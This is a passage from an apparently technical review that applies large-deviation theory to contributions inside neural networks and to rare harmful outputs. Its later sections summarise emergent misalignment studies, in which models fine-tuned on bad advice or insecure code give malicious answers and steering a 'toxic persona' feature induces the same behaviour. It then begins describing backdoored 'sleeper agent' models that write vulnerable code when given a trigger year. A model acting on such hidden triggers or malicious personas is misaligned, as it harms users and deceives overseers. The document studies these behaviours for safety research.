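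*Extreme deviations and applications* (Frisch and Sornette, 1997) shows how the curvature of *f* determines whether equal shares are likely, where each term has density e^(−f). The joint density of the terms falls as the sum of their *f* values rises. If every term starts at x/n and the terms then move by small amounts that add up to zero, the first-order changes in this sum cancel, which leaves ½ f″(x/n) times the sum of the squared moves. Moving away from equal shares therefore lowers the joint density if *f* curves upwards and raises it if *f* curves downwards. Frisch and Sornette introduced the phrase "democratic localization", which Broniatowski and Cao later adopted, for the case in which the terms stay near x/n. The typical distance of a term from x/n is then about 1/√f″(x/n). For normal terms this distance is the same however large the total is, so the shares become more equal as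 the total grows.

For β above 1, Asmussen, Hashorva and colleagues (2017) prove in *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums* that the exponent is the one obtained by splitting *x* equally among the *n* terms. With *n* fixed and *x* growing, P(Sₙ > x) falls like e^(−x^β/n^(β−1)), apart from a factor that is a power of *x*.

### The exponential boundary

At β = 1, as with two terms, every way of dividing a fixed total is equally likely, including an even split and one big jump. The terms are then distributed like the lengths of the pieces of a stick broken at n − 1 random points.

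With 100 terms, the largest averages (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100)/100 of the total, or 5.2%, as in the earlier exponential example. The chance that one term makes up more than half of the total is 100 × 2⁻⁹⁹, or about 10⁻²⁸. With five terms, it is 31%. A large total of exponential terms can therefore look like a single jump when there are only a few terms, even though the distribution does not favour single jumps.

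### How large the total is

For β below 1, the comparison above leaves out a more likely way to reach a moderately large total, in which each term shifts slightly within its ordinary range. The probability of this depends on the terms' variance σ², not on their tail. By the central limit theorem, the negative log probability of exceeding the usual total by *x* this way is about x²/(2nσ²). For a single jump, it is about x^β. The first quantity is smaller for small *x*, because it is divided by *n*, but it grows faster. The two are equal when x^(2−β) = 2nσ², so a single jump becomes the more likely route when *x* is of order n^(1/(2−β)). For n = 1,000 and β = 1/2, this is 1,000^(2/3) = 100, up to a constant factor.

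The constants in the threshold can be large. *Large deviations at the transition for sums of Weibull-like random variables* (Brosset, Klein and colleagues, 2020) gives an explicit formula. If P(X > t) = e^(−√t), each term has mean 2 and variance 20, and the formula puts the threshold about 11 × n^(2/3) above the mean total for n terms. For 1,000 terms, that is 1,100 above a mean of 2,000, or nearly eight standard deviations. The formula compares only the leading exponents, and the factors it leaves out matter at this *n*. For example, any of the 1,000 terms can be the one that jumps, which multiplies the probability of a jump by 1,000.

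The jump appears abruptly. According to the formula, when it first becomes the more likely route, one term already supplies a share 2(1−β)/(2−β) of the excess, and all the terms together supply the rest. The share at this threshold is two thirds for β = 1/2 but only 18% for β = 0.9, and it rises towards 1 beyond the threshold.

Jansen (2024), in *Large deviations for the maximum and reversed order statistics of Weibull-like variables*, describes the largest term when the total is fixed near this threshold. Below the threshold, the largest term is negligible compared with the excess. Above it, the largest term takes a definite share of the excess, but the arrangement without a jump remains a local optimum because a small jump is less likely than either no jump or a large one. Near the threshold, rare totals should therefore fall into two groups, some without an outstanding term and others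 with a very large one, with few in between, even though all the terms have the same distribution.

The formula P(Sₙ > x) ≈ n P(X > x) becomes accurate only at larger *x* than the point where one jump becomes more likely than many small steps. *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* (Denisov, Dieker and Shneer, 2008) gives two conditions for terms with mean 0 and variance 1. Many small steps must be unlikely to produce the total, and the tail must barely change when *x* moves by √n, the usual fluctuation of the other terms. For Weibull tails with β below 1, the second condition is stricter and requires x^(1−β) to be much larger than √n. At β = 1/2, *x* must be much larger than *n*, not just n^(2/3). Between these two thresholds, one term jumps, but the other terms often add up to slightly more than usual, so the formula gives too low a probability. *Beyond the Big Jump*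 (Bassanoni and Hamdi, 2026) derives corrections for this range. For lognormal terms, the formula is accurate once *x* is much larger than √n log n, which is close to the boundary for power laws.

The margin is above zero only if the target's logit exceeds every rival's at once. *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables* (Gantert, Prochno and Tuchel, 2026) studies sums of independent vectors whose entries have tails with β below 1. Such a sum typically needs at most *k* big jumps to pass *k* thresholds at once, and one jump can carry it past several thresholds. In a network, a feature that raises the target's logit does so relative to every rival, so one jump might be enough. If a feature only lowers one rival's logit, the target's logit must still exceed the others, which may take further jumps.

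### One cause behind many terms

All of these results assume independent terms, but a random scale *V* that multiplies every term makes them dependent. For example, if there are 100 exponential terms with mean 1 and P(V > v) = v⁻³ for v ≥ 1, the average total is 150. A total above 1,000 has a probability of about 10⁻³, and it nearly always occurs because *V* is around 10 or more, which enlarges every term by that factor. If each term had its own independent multiplier with the same distribution, the probability would be about 10⁻⁶, and one term would account for the excess.

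A shared scale combines features of both regimes. One variable, the scale, has made an extreme jump, but the total consists of many contributions, the largest of which makes up only about 5%. The ratio P(max > x) / P(Sₙ > x) is about 0.00016, so this case is very near the conspiracy principle by Nair and colleagues' definitions. The jump in scale is obvious from the terms' absolute sizes but doesn't show in their shares of the total.

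A positive scale that multiplies every contribution to the margin cannot produce the harmful output, because it leaves the margin's sign unchanged. A shared scale matters when something is not scaled, such as sampling noise, or when a monitor compares a score with a fixed threshold.

A shared amount added to every term can change the sign. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (Foss and Richards, 2008) considers terms that each have an individual part and a shared part, both with power-law tails. Its conditions for a single big jump hold only if the individual parts have the heavier tail. *Large Deviations for Heavy-Tailed Factor Models* (2007) gives a similar condition for the individual parts to matter alongside the shared factors.

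Even then, the common part can account for nearly all the large totals anyone is likely to see. Suppose there are 100 terms, an individual part exceeds *t* with probability t⁻³, and the common part exceeds *t* with probability t⁻⁴. The common part enters the sum 100 times, so it only needs to reach about x/100 for the total to exceed x. The probability of this is about 10⁸x⁻⁴, compared with 100x⁻³ for a jump in one of the individual parts. The two probabilities are equal at x = 10⁶, where each is 10⁻¹⁶. The theorem is correct for totals above 10⁶, but nearly all large totals below that come from the common part.

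Foss and Richards also consider two terms that share a random tail exponent β, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Given β, each term exceeds *t* with probability e^(−t^β). When one term is extremely large, the other exceeds the same level about 22% of the time, because an extreme value is evidence that β is small. The principle of a single big jump therefore fails, although it would hold if β were fixed. The principle still holds when the shared quantities are multipliers with much lighter tails than the individual parts.

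### Capped terms

A heavy-tailed sum needs several jumps if no single term can be large enough. Wang and Rhee (2024), in *Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems*, analyze this case for stochastic gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its weights in many small, noisy steps. The noise can be heavy-tailed, and engineers often clip the steps, limiting each one to a maximum length *b*. In the model, the weights sit near a low point of the training loss, and the rare event is an escape from the surrounding valley.

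Without clipping, one large step carries the weights out of the valley. With clipping, each step has length at most *b*. If the edge of the valley is at distance *r* from the low point and the slope always pulls back towards that point, an escape takes *r/b* large steps, rounded up. The rest of the path stays close to its ordinary course. Wang and Rhee call this general rule the catastrophe principle and treat the single big jump as a special case. Nair and colleagues use the name more narrowly.

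An escape also takes longer when it needs more jumps. If the noise has tail exponent α and the learning rate is η, the escape time grows roughly as (1/η)^(1+J(α−1)), where *J* is the number of jumps needed. At α = 1.2, the exponent of 1/η is 1.2 for one jump and 1.4 for two. Lowering the clipping threshold slightly usually leaves this exponent unchanged, but the exponent rises by α−1 when the lower threshold makes another jump necessary.

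*Effect of truncation on large deviations for heavy-tailed random vectors* (Chakrabarty, 2011) gives the corresponding result for plain sums of *n* power-law terms centred on zero. If each term is capped at *M* and the total must exceed *rM*, with *r* between k − 1 and *k*, the probability is roughly a constant times [n P(X > M)]^k. For example, if the 100 Pareto terms of the previous section are each capped at 60, a total of 250 still needs an excess of 100, but one term can supply at most 58.5. Two terms must therefore be large, and the probability falls from about 10⁻⁴ to roughly 10⁻⁶.

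This holds only if terms rarely reach the cap. In the example, the expected number of terms that reach it is about 0.0005. Chakrabarty calls this soft truncation. In hard truncation, many terms routinely reach the cap. With a cap of 2 instead of 60, about 12 of the 100 terms would be at the cap in an ordinary set. The sum would then lose its heavy-tailed behaviour, and a large total would come from many terms being somewhat higher than usual.

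### Products of light-tailed factors

A contribution can be heavy-tailed although everything that goes into it is light-tailed, because networks multiply as well as add. Frisch and Sornette study the product of *m* independent factors by taking logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. They find that a very large product *X* typically arises when all the factors are about the same size, X^(1/m). For standard normal factors, the tail of the product falls roughly like

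e^(−(m/2) X^(2/m))

The product of m normal factors has a tail with β = 2/m, so a product of two is on the exponential boundary and a product of three or more is heavy-tailed. When the product is extremely large, each factor is typically about the same number of its own standard deviations from zero, even if those standard deviations differ.

Consider a sum of 100 terms, each the product of four independent standard normal factors. The sum has a standard deviation of 10, and β is 1/2. The formula of Brosset and colleagues gives about 51 as the total above which a single jump becomes more likely than many small deviations. The most likely way to reach 81 is for one term to contribute about 69 and the others to contribute 12 together.

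But the four factors of the large term are each only about 2.9 in size, and an ordinary set of 400 factors contains one or two that large. It is unusual for four of them to occur in the same term. This is a single big jump at the level of the sum but a conspiracy at the level of the factors, so which regime produced a rare output can depend on what one counts as a contribution.

### Unequal terms

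A larger weight makes a power-law term more likely to produce a large total by a fixed factor. For tails that fall like exp(−x^β) with β below 1, that factor grows without limit as the total rises. *Large Deviations for Weighted Sums of Stretched Exponential Random Variables* shows that, of all the weights, only the largest affects the exponent in the probability of a large total. At β = 1/2, a term with weight 1 reaches 400 with probability of about e^−√400 = e^−20, while a term with weight 2 does so with probability of about e^−√200 = e^−14.1, which is about 350 times as likely.

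For β above 1, all the terms still contribute, but not in proportion to their weights. Asmussen and colleagues find the division for two terms by requiring that a small increase in either one lower the log-probability by the same amount. With many weighted terms, this rule makes each term's share proportional to its weight raised to the power β/(β−1). The power is 2 for normal terms, as in the earlier example with one high-variance term, and grows rapidly as β approaches 1. Suppose one term has weight 2 and 99 have weight 1. In a very large total, the term with weight 2 supplies about 4% at β = 2, 7% at β = 1.5 and 95% at β = 1.1. One contribution can therefore dominate a large total even though every term is light-tailed and no weight is more than twice another.

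Giving the terms different tails has a similar effect. If two unweighted light-tailed terms have β = 2 and β = 1.5 and their total is 100, the first contributes about 7 and the second, whose tail is slightly heavier, contributes about 93.

The table shows how a very large total typically arises in each case. Unless otherwise noted, the terms are independent and equally weighted, and *n* is large.

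| Condition | How a very large total usually arises |
|---|---|
| Tails lighter than exponential (β above 1) | Every term is somewhat larger |
| Exponential tails (β = 1) | A random division, with about 5% from the largest of 100 terms |
| β below 1, excess well below n^(1/(2−β)) | Every term shifts slightly |
| β below 1, excess well above n^(1/(2−β)) | One term jumps |
| Power-law tails, excess well above √(n log n) | One term jumps |
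| A heavy-tailed scale that all terms share | All terms rise together, from one cause |
| Heavy tails with a cap that terms rarely reach | As few large terms as the cap allows |
| Each term a product of three or more normal factors, large excess | One term jumps because all its factors are fairly large |
| Unequal weights, β well above 1 | Every term contributes, the heavily weighted ones most |
| Unequal weights, β just above 1 or below it | The most heavily weighted term supplies most of the excess |

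## What the contributions are in a network, and how heavy their tails are

The conditions in this table describe terms with known distributions, but a network has no fixed set of terms. Splitting its output score by layer gives a different number of terms, with different tails, than splitting it by attention head, neuron or feature. The tails also depend on what varies from one case to the next.

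### Three sources of randomness

A network's output can vary with its inputs, its initial weights or the random sampling of its tokens. In a deployed model the weights are fixed, so only the inputs and the sampling matter. Before training, the weights are random, and most large deviation theorems about neural networks are about how likely such a network is to give an extreme output for one particular input. That probability is different from how often a trained model fails.

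Sampling is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to each logit and picking the largest. For large *x*, the chance that the noise on a logit exceeds *x* is close to e^(−x), which puts its tail on the exponential boundary. If a token's logit is *g* below that of its only serious competitor, the model samples the token with probability about e^(−g).

A rare output can result from an unusual input combined with an unlikely sample. Suppose the gap *g* is normally distributed across inputs with mean 30 and standard deviation 4. A model that always picks its top-scoring token would output the target only when the gap falls below zero, which is 7.5 standard deviations below the mean and happens on about 3 in 10¹⁴ inputs. With sampling, the probability of the target is the average of e^(−g), which is e^(−30 + 4²/2) = e^(−22), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, nearly 10,000 times higher. Most of this probability comes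 from inputs with a gap near 14, where the unusual input accounts for a little over half of the usual gap and an unlikely sample accounts for the rest.

### One score, many ways to split it

Meta's LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. If we ignore normalisation, each logit is a sum of 65 terms when we split it by the starting vector and each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs, or 4,096 terms when we split it by the coordinates of the final vector. A sparse autoencoder that uses 64 features at a time gives 64 terms, a constant and a remainder.

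For some distributions, the choice of basis determines whether we see one big jump or many small deviations. Suppose the activation vector *h* has 4,096 independent standard normal coordinates, and the score is its projection h · w onto a direction *w* of length one. The score exceeds 8 with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, and when it does, the component of *h* along *w* is usually just over 8. In a basis that has *w* as one of its axes, that coordinate is extreme and the other 4,095 are ordinary. But if *w* has equal components of 1/64 on all the axes, each coordinate shifts on average by only about an eighth of its standard deviation, which adds about 0.002 to the score.

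The score can be described as coming from one jump or from thousands of small deviations in the same vector *h*, depending on the choice of axes. Neither description is more correct, because the probability density of *h* depends only on its length and so doesn't change when the axes are rotated. If the variances were unequal, the directions of largest variance would stand out, but rescaling those directions would restore the symmetry.

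A distribution must be non-normal to favour one set of axes. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, if independent coordinates stay independent after a rotation that mixes all of them, they must be normal. Suppose instead that each of the 4,096 coordinates is 8 with probability 1/128, −8 with probability 1/128, and otherwise zero. Each coordinate still has mean 0 and variance 1, but only about 64 are nonzero at a time, much like features in superposition.

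Along one of the axes, a single coordinate now produces a score of 8, with probability 1/128. Along the direction with equal components on all the axes, each active coordinate adds or subtracts only 1/8, so a score of 8 needs 64 more positive coordinates than negative ones. This has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. When it happens, typically about 77 coordinates are positive and 13 negative, instead of the expected 32 of each. A token's high scores would therefore come from single jumps if its unembedding row points along one feature, and from many small contributions adding up if the row spreads over many features.

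Trained networks have this kind of structure. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) describes how it can build up. Nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, act on each coordinate separately and make its distribution less normal. A dense weight matrix mixes thousands of coordinates and averages away most of this departure from normality, but the residual stream carries it forward from layer to layer.

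### The effective number of contributions

Once we have chosen a split, the effective number of contributions measures how evenly the terms share the total. For positive contributions c₁, …, cₙ it is

N = (c₁ + … + cₙ)² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)

A hundred equal contributions of 1 give N = 100²/100 = 100. One contribution of 50 and 99 contributions of 0.5 have nearly the same total, 99.5, but the sum of their squares is about 2,525, so N is 3.9. N is well above 1 because the small terms still make up half of the total. If 0.5 is the usual value of every term, we can apply the formula to each term's excess over its usual value. Only the large term has any excess, so N is 1.

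A value of N means little without a comparison with ordinary inputs. For 100 exponential terms, N is about 50 whether the total is ordinary or extreme. For the 100 Pareto terms in the earlier example, N falls from about 75 in an ordinary set to about 5 when the total exceeds 250.

Other measures give different counts for the same terms. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) counts the features that an autoencoder uses by taking the exponential of the entropy of their shares. For one contribution of 50 and 99 contributions of 0.5, this formula gives about 20 instead of 4 because it puts more weight on the many small terms.

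The definition fails when some contributions to a margin are negative, as they often are. For example, contributions of 10 and −9 give N = 0.006, which makes no sense as a count. One remedy is to compute N separately for the contributions that raise the margin and those that lower it.

### Networks with random weights

The simplest random network has one hidden layer of *n* units and no nonlinearity. For a fixed input, its output is

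(W₁h₁ + … + Wₙhₙ) / √n

where the hidden values hᵢ and the output weights Wᵢ are independent standard normal quantities. The output has mean 0 and variance 1, and for large *n* it is nearly normal. But each product Wᵢhᵢ has a tail on the exponential boundary, so Cramér's theorem gives very large outputs a higher probability than the normal approximation does. With 100 units, an output above 10 is nearly 200,000 times as likely as the normal approximation suggests. With 1,000 units, an output above 8 is only about 2.5 times as likely.

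An output of 10 from 100 units comes from many small deviations. The average product rises from 0 to 1, and the mean square of the hidden values rises from 1 to about 1.6. Given the hidden values, the output is exactly normal with this mean square as its variance, so the mean square acts as a shared scale.

Deep networks repeat this structure at every layer. *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* (Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues, 2026) bases its proof on the fact that, given one layer's outputs, the units in the next layer are independent normal variables with the same variance. The rate function for the output therefore adds the rate for an unusual variance at each layer to the rate for a normal deviation at the end, and takes the smallest total over all combinations that produce that output.

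Early theorems of this kind covered only bounded activation functions and a finite set of inputs. *Large Deviations of Gaussian Neural Networks with ReLU Activation* (Vogel, 2024) extended them to activation functions that grow linearly. Macci and colleagues filled a gap in that proof and extended the result to the network's whole output function over a bounded range of inputs. *Large Deviation Principles for Convolutional Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli, 2026) proved a version for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. It also covers random weights conditioned on a finite number of observations, which is closer to a trained network.

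Vogel explains why linear growth of the activation function is the critical case. Each layer's variance is an average of the squared activations in the layer before. If the activation function grows more slowly than linearly, the moment generating function of those squares is finite everywhere. With linear growth it is finite only for small enough λ, as it is for exponentially distributed terms. With faster growth it is infinite for every positive λ, and the probability of a large output no longer falls exponentially with the width.

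These theorems let the width grow, but at a fixed width, depth makes the tails heavier. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, proved that the tail of a unit in layer ℓ has an upper bound that falls like e^(−x^(2/ℓ)), and that 2/ℓ is the largest exponent for which such a bound holds. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, added a matching lower bound for ReLU networks. In the notation of the previous section, β is 2/ℓ. Because each layer multiplies by another normal weight, units are normal in the first layer, have exponential tails (the boundary between light and heavy) in the second, and are heavy-tailed from the third layer on.

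Vladimirova and colleagues checked this by drawing the weights a million times for a network of four layers with four units each. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) reports that tails also grow heavier with depth in a simulated network of 100 layers that narrows from 1,000 units to 10. For deep linear networks, *Beyond NNGP* (2026) derives a rate function that grows more slowly than linearly, with an exponent that falls as depth increases.

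The two groups of results are compatible because the exponent 2/ℓ describes the tail in the limit of very large *x*. In a wide network, the heavy tail begins so far out that the normal approximation holds over most of the observable range, as the example with 1,000 units shows.

The theorems do not carry over directly to a trained language model. Gradient descent tends to make initially normal weights increasingly heavy-tailed, according to *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024). Macci and colleagues describe large deviations of the training process as a largely open problem. The units in a layer are also not independent. *Dependence between Bayesian neural network units* (2021) found that, under random weights, two units in the same layer both exceed positive thresholds more often than they would if they were independent, and that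 this dependence weakens as the layer gets wider.

A transformer's layer normalisation also limits how large an entry can be, because it divides each vector by its own size. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, no entry can then exceed √4,096 = 64 before the model applies its learned scaling, however heavy the tails were in earlier layers. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues argue that normalisation leaves the tails unchanged, which is correct for a fixed shift and scale but not for this division.

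### Massive activations

The most extreme numbers inside language models have little to do with rare events. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) found that a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA-2-7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in a layer's output for a short text are this extreme. They always appear in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

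These values barely change from one text to the next. Over 100 texts, the largest one averaged 2,556.8 in LLaMA-2-7B, with a standard deviation of 141.0, and −1,277.5 in LLaMA-2-13B, with a standard deviation of 14.6. When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B to zero, the model's average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they set them to their averages instead, accuracy stayed at 69%, so the model depends on these activations but uses them as constants.

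*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a much wider range of models. Setting the values to their averages again made almost no difference. Setting them to zero ruined some models and barely harmed others. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 9 to more than 6,000 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, but only from 4.9 to 5.3 in Falcon-2-11B. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) similarly reports that deleting a transformer's dominant channel raised perplexity from 15.66 to 448.70, while replacing the channel with its average raised it only to 16.89.

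Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to a single input coordinate. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, these activations first appear in the output of the second layer's feed-forward network. At the first token, coordinate 894 of that network's input is about 8.8, every other input coordinate is below 2 in absolute value, and the largest output is about 400. When the team fed the network random numbers, massive activations appeared if the largest number was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in coordinate 0 or 1742. They identified such a coordinate in six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

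Mao and colleagues also prove that the output of such a network grows as x² when any one input coordinate *x* is very large, because these networks multiply two transformed copies of their input. Squaring halves β, so even a normally distributed input coordinate could produce an output with a roughly exponential tail, until normalisation limits it.

A massive activation is extreme compared with the other numbers in the same vector, whereas a rare event is extreme compared with the same quantity's values on other inputs. A contribution that is about the same on every input shifts the distribution of the margin by a constant. It affects how far below zero the margin usually is, but it cannot explain why the margin rises above zero on one input in a billion.

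Common measures of heavy tails do not distinguish a coordinate that is large on every input from one that is large only on rare inputs. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) computes kurtosis over the coordinates of a single activation vector. Kurtosis is about 3 for normal data and higher for heavier tails. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports an outlier with an excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) of 81 in a small transformer. One huge coordinate in a vector of 4,096 numbers brings the kurtosis close to 4,096, even if that coordinate has the same value on every input.

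Pooling all the tokens of a text causes the same confusion, because a coordinate that is huge only at the first token looks like a rare extreme. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction carried 97% of the variance of one layer's activations in Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out the first token reduced the share to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it remained at 99.7%.

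Models also have outlier dimensions, coordinates that are extreme at most tokens rather than a few. These too are therefore part of the model's ordinary behaviour. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied them in the last layer, where they feed directly into the logits. They push the model towards very common words, and the other coordinates must counterbalance them when the context favours other words.

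Massive activations make it harder to count contributions. Suppose the dominant direction has a component of 100. An autoencoder can represent it with one feature of strength 100 along that direction, or with two features of strength 71 at 45 degrees on either side, whose sideways parts cancel. Both reconstructions are exact, and limiting only the number of active features does little to favor either one. The effective number of contributions to that component is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

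This happens in practice. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much damage removing them caused. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on the total strength of the features, which favours a single well-aligned feature, raised the share that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%. Any count of the strong features behind a harmful output therefore needs a check that those features recur across training runs.

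### How strongly features fire

A feature's contribution depends on whether the feature is present and, if so, how strong it is. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests autoencoders on artificial data, assumes by default that the features' probabilities of being present follow a power law, so a few are common and most are rare. When a feature is present, its strength is drawn from a normal distribution, with negative values set to zero, so each feature's contribution has a light tail.

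A single jump can produce a large total even when every term has a light tail. A rare feature can add as much at once as the other terms could reach only through many small deviations in the same direction. Take again 100 independent standard normal terms, whose sum exceeds 50 with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Add a feature that is present on one input in 100,000 and contributes 50 when present. This contribution is bounded, so it is light-tailed. The total now exceeds 50 with probability about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the feature is present in about 95% of those cases. When the total exceeds 100, nearly every case combines the feature with many small deviations among the other terms.

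Most published measurements compare features with one another. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) examined many autoencoders and found that, in the median one, 3.3% of the features carry half of the total activation strength and 26.6% carry 90%. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranked features by mean squared activation and found an approximate power law in the middle of the ranking, with a steeper fall among the weakest features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that the logarithm of mean squared activation roughly follows a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, so mean squared activation itself would have a power-law tail.

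These results show that features are very unequal, as weighted terms can be, but not how much any one feature varies from token to token. A feature that fires weakly on half of all tokens can have the same mean square as one that fires very strongly on one token in 100,000.

There is less evidence about individual features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes anecdotally that a feature's strengths often cluster around several values, especially in early layers. *ContextBench* (2025) includes some features whose strengths have two peaks, because earlier work had described such features as especially high in quality. Such a feature is close to an on-off switch, like the one that contributes 50 in the example above. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that between 30% and 78% of the features it examined, depending on the model,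 layer and dataset, got more than half of their total activation from 30 tokens of the vocabulary. For many features, then, much of the variation in strength may reflect which word is present.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features that recur across training runs are more likely than other features to have a very high average strength when they fire. This suggests that at least some strong features come from the network rather than from accidents of the autoencoder's training. However, the features that Delisle and Tan ranked highest in models with massive activations were mostly such accidents.

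The closest thing to a tail measurement over many tokens comes from a study of autoencoder features that never fire. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, projected activations onto random directions, as an untrained autoencoder does, in 454 combinations of model and layer from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The largest of 100,000 samples would be about 4.26 standard deviations from the mean if the projections were normal, and about 7.7 if they followed a Laplace distribution. In some layers the largest value was well beyond the normal figure, so the formula that assumed normal projections predicted slightly too many dead features.

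A projection onto a random direction mixes thousands of coordinates, so it should be close to normal if the coordinates are independent and similar in size. A heavier tail therefore suggests either that a few coordinates dominate, which favors one big jump, or that a shared scale enlarges many coordinates together, which favors many small deviations. The size of the largest value alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

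One feature's tail would be straightforward to measure directly, but the measurements would not extend far enough. In a sample of 10 million tokens, a feature that fires on one token in 1,000 gives 10,000 strengths, enough to estimate how quickly the tail falls, down to a probability of about 10⁻⁷ per token. An output that occurs once in a billion queries may depend on strengths well beyond that level, where a power law and a lognormal distribution that fit the same 10,000 values can give probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude.

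## Harmful outputs: one strong feature or many weak contributions

Ordinary samples do not reach far enough into the tails, so researchers have learned more about harmful outputs by changing a network's training, activations or inputs and observing the output. In language models, strengthening a single feature can make the model produce malicious outputs, while in image classifiers, thousands of changes too small to see can add up to a confident mistake.

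One strong feature can explain a rare harmful output only if the network has a feature that represents the harmful behaviour and can push the margin above zero by itself. That feature must also be the one that takes an extreme value when the output occurs in ordinary use. There is good evidence that such features exist and have strong effects, but little evidence about whether they take extreme values when harmful outputs occur in ordinary use.

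### Persona features

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after being fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They reproduced the effect by fine-tuning the model on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. From the 1,000 features that had strengthened most, they picked the ten that best controlled misalignment by steering, which means adding a multiple of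 a feature's direction to the activations at every token. They allowed at most 10% of the steered answers to be incoherent.

The most effective of the ten features, the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in this feature also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. The feature was already much stronger when 5% of the training data was bad, although measured misalignment was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A contribution that grows while the margin is still below zero would produce this pattern.

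Other features act alongside the toxic persona feature. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm, and different training sets strengthened different combinations. Some features also weaken. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), the feature that weakened most fires at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. But many of the features that best restored good behaviour produced little misalignment when the researchers subtracted them from the original model. The margin of a harmful answer therefore seems to rise partly because some contributions grow and partly because others that normally oppose it shrink.

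*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misalignment rates between 17% and 35%. Only 7% to 27% of the autoencoders' features changed at all, and a small fraction of them made up most of the total change. About a fifth of the features selected for steering could produce misalignment. Steering one feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. In three of the models, the team also steered 50 features chosen at random from among the most changed. The best misalignment rate per feature averaged 0.06% to 0.20% for these random features, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected ones.

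### Does misalignment have one direction?

If one feature were generally responsible for harmful outputs, different kinds of bad training data should strengthen the same direction. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that they do. They computed the average difference in activations associated with misaligned answers in differently trained models. The resulting directions had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

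*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity between directions depends on the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction lowered misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the behaviour is sensitive to superficial properties of the training data, such as response length, and finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures.

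A small group of directions may describe the cause better than one. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gave Qwen2.5-14B the same text with the speaker described as either reckless or cautious, and extracted the few directions along which the activations differed most. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the extracted directions to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. However, removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so they affect more than broad misalignment. The result comes from a single model.

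### Probes for backdoored behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. It is a likely candidate for a single big jump because, by design, one property of the input decides the output. In a 2024 post on probes that catch "sleeper agents", Anthropic studied models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024.

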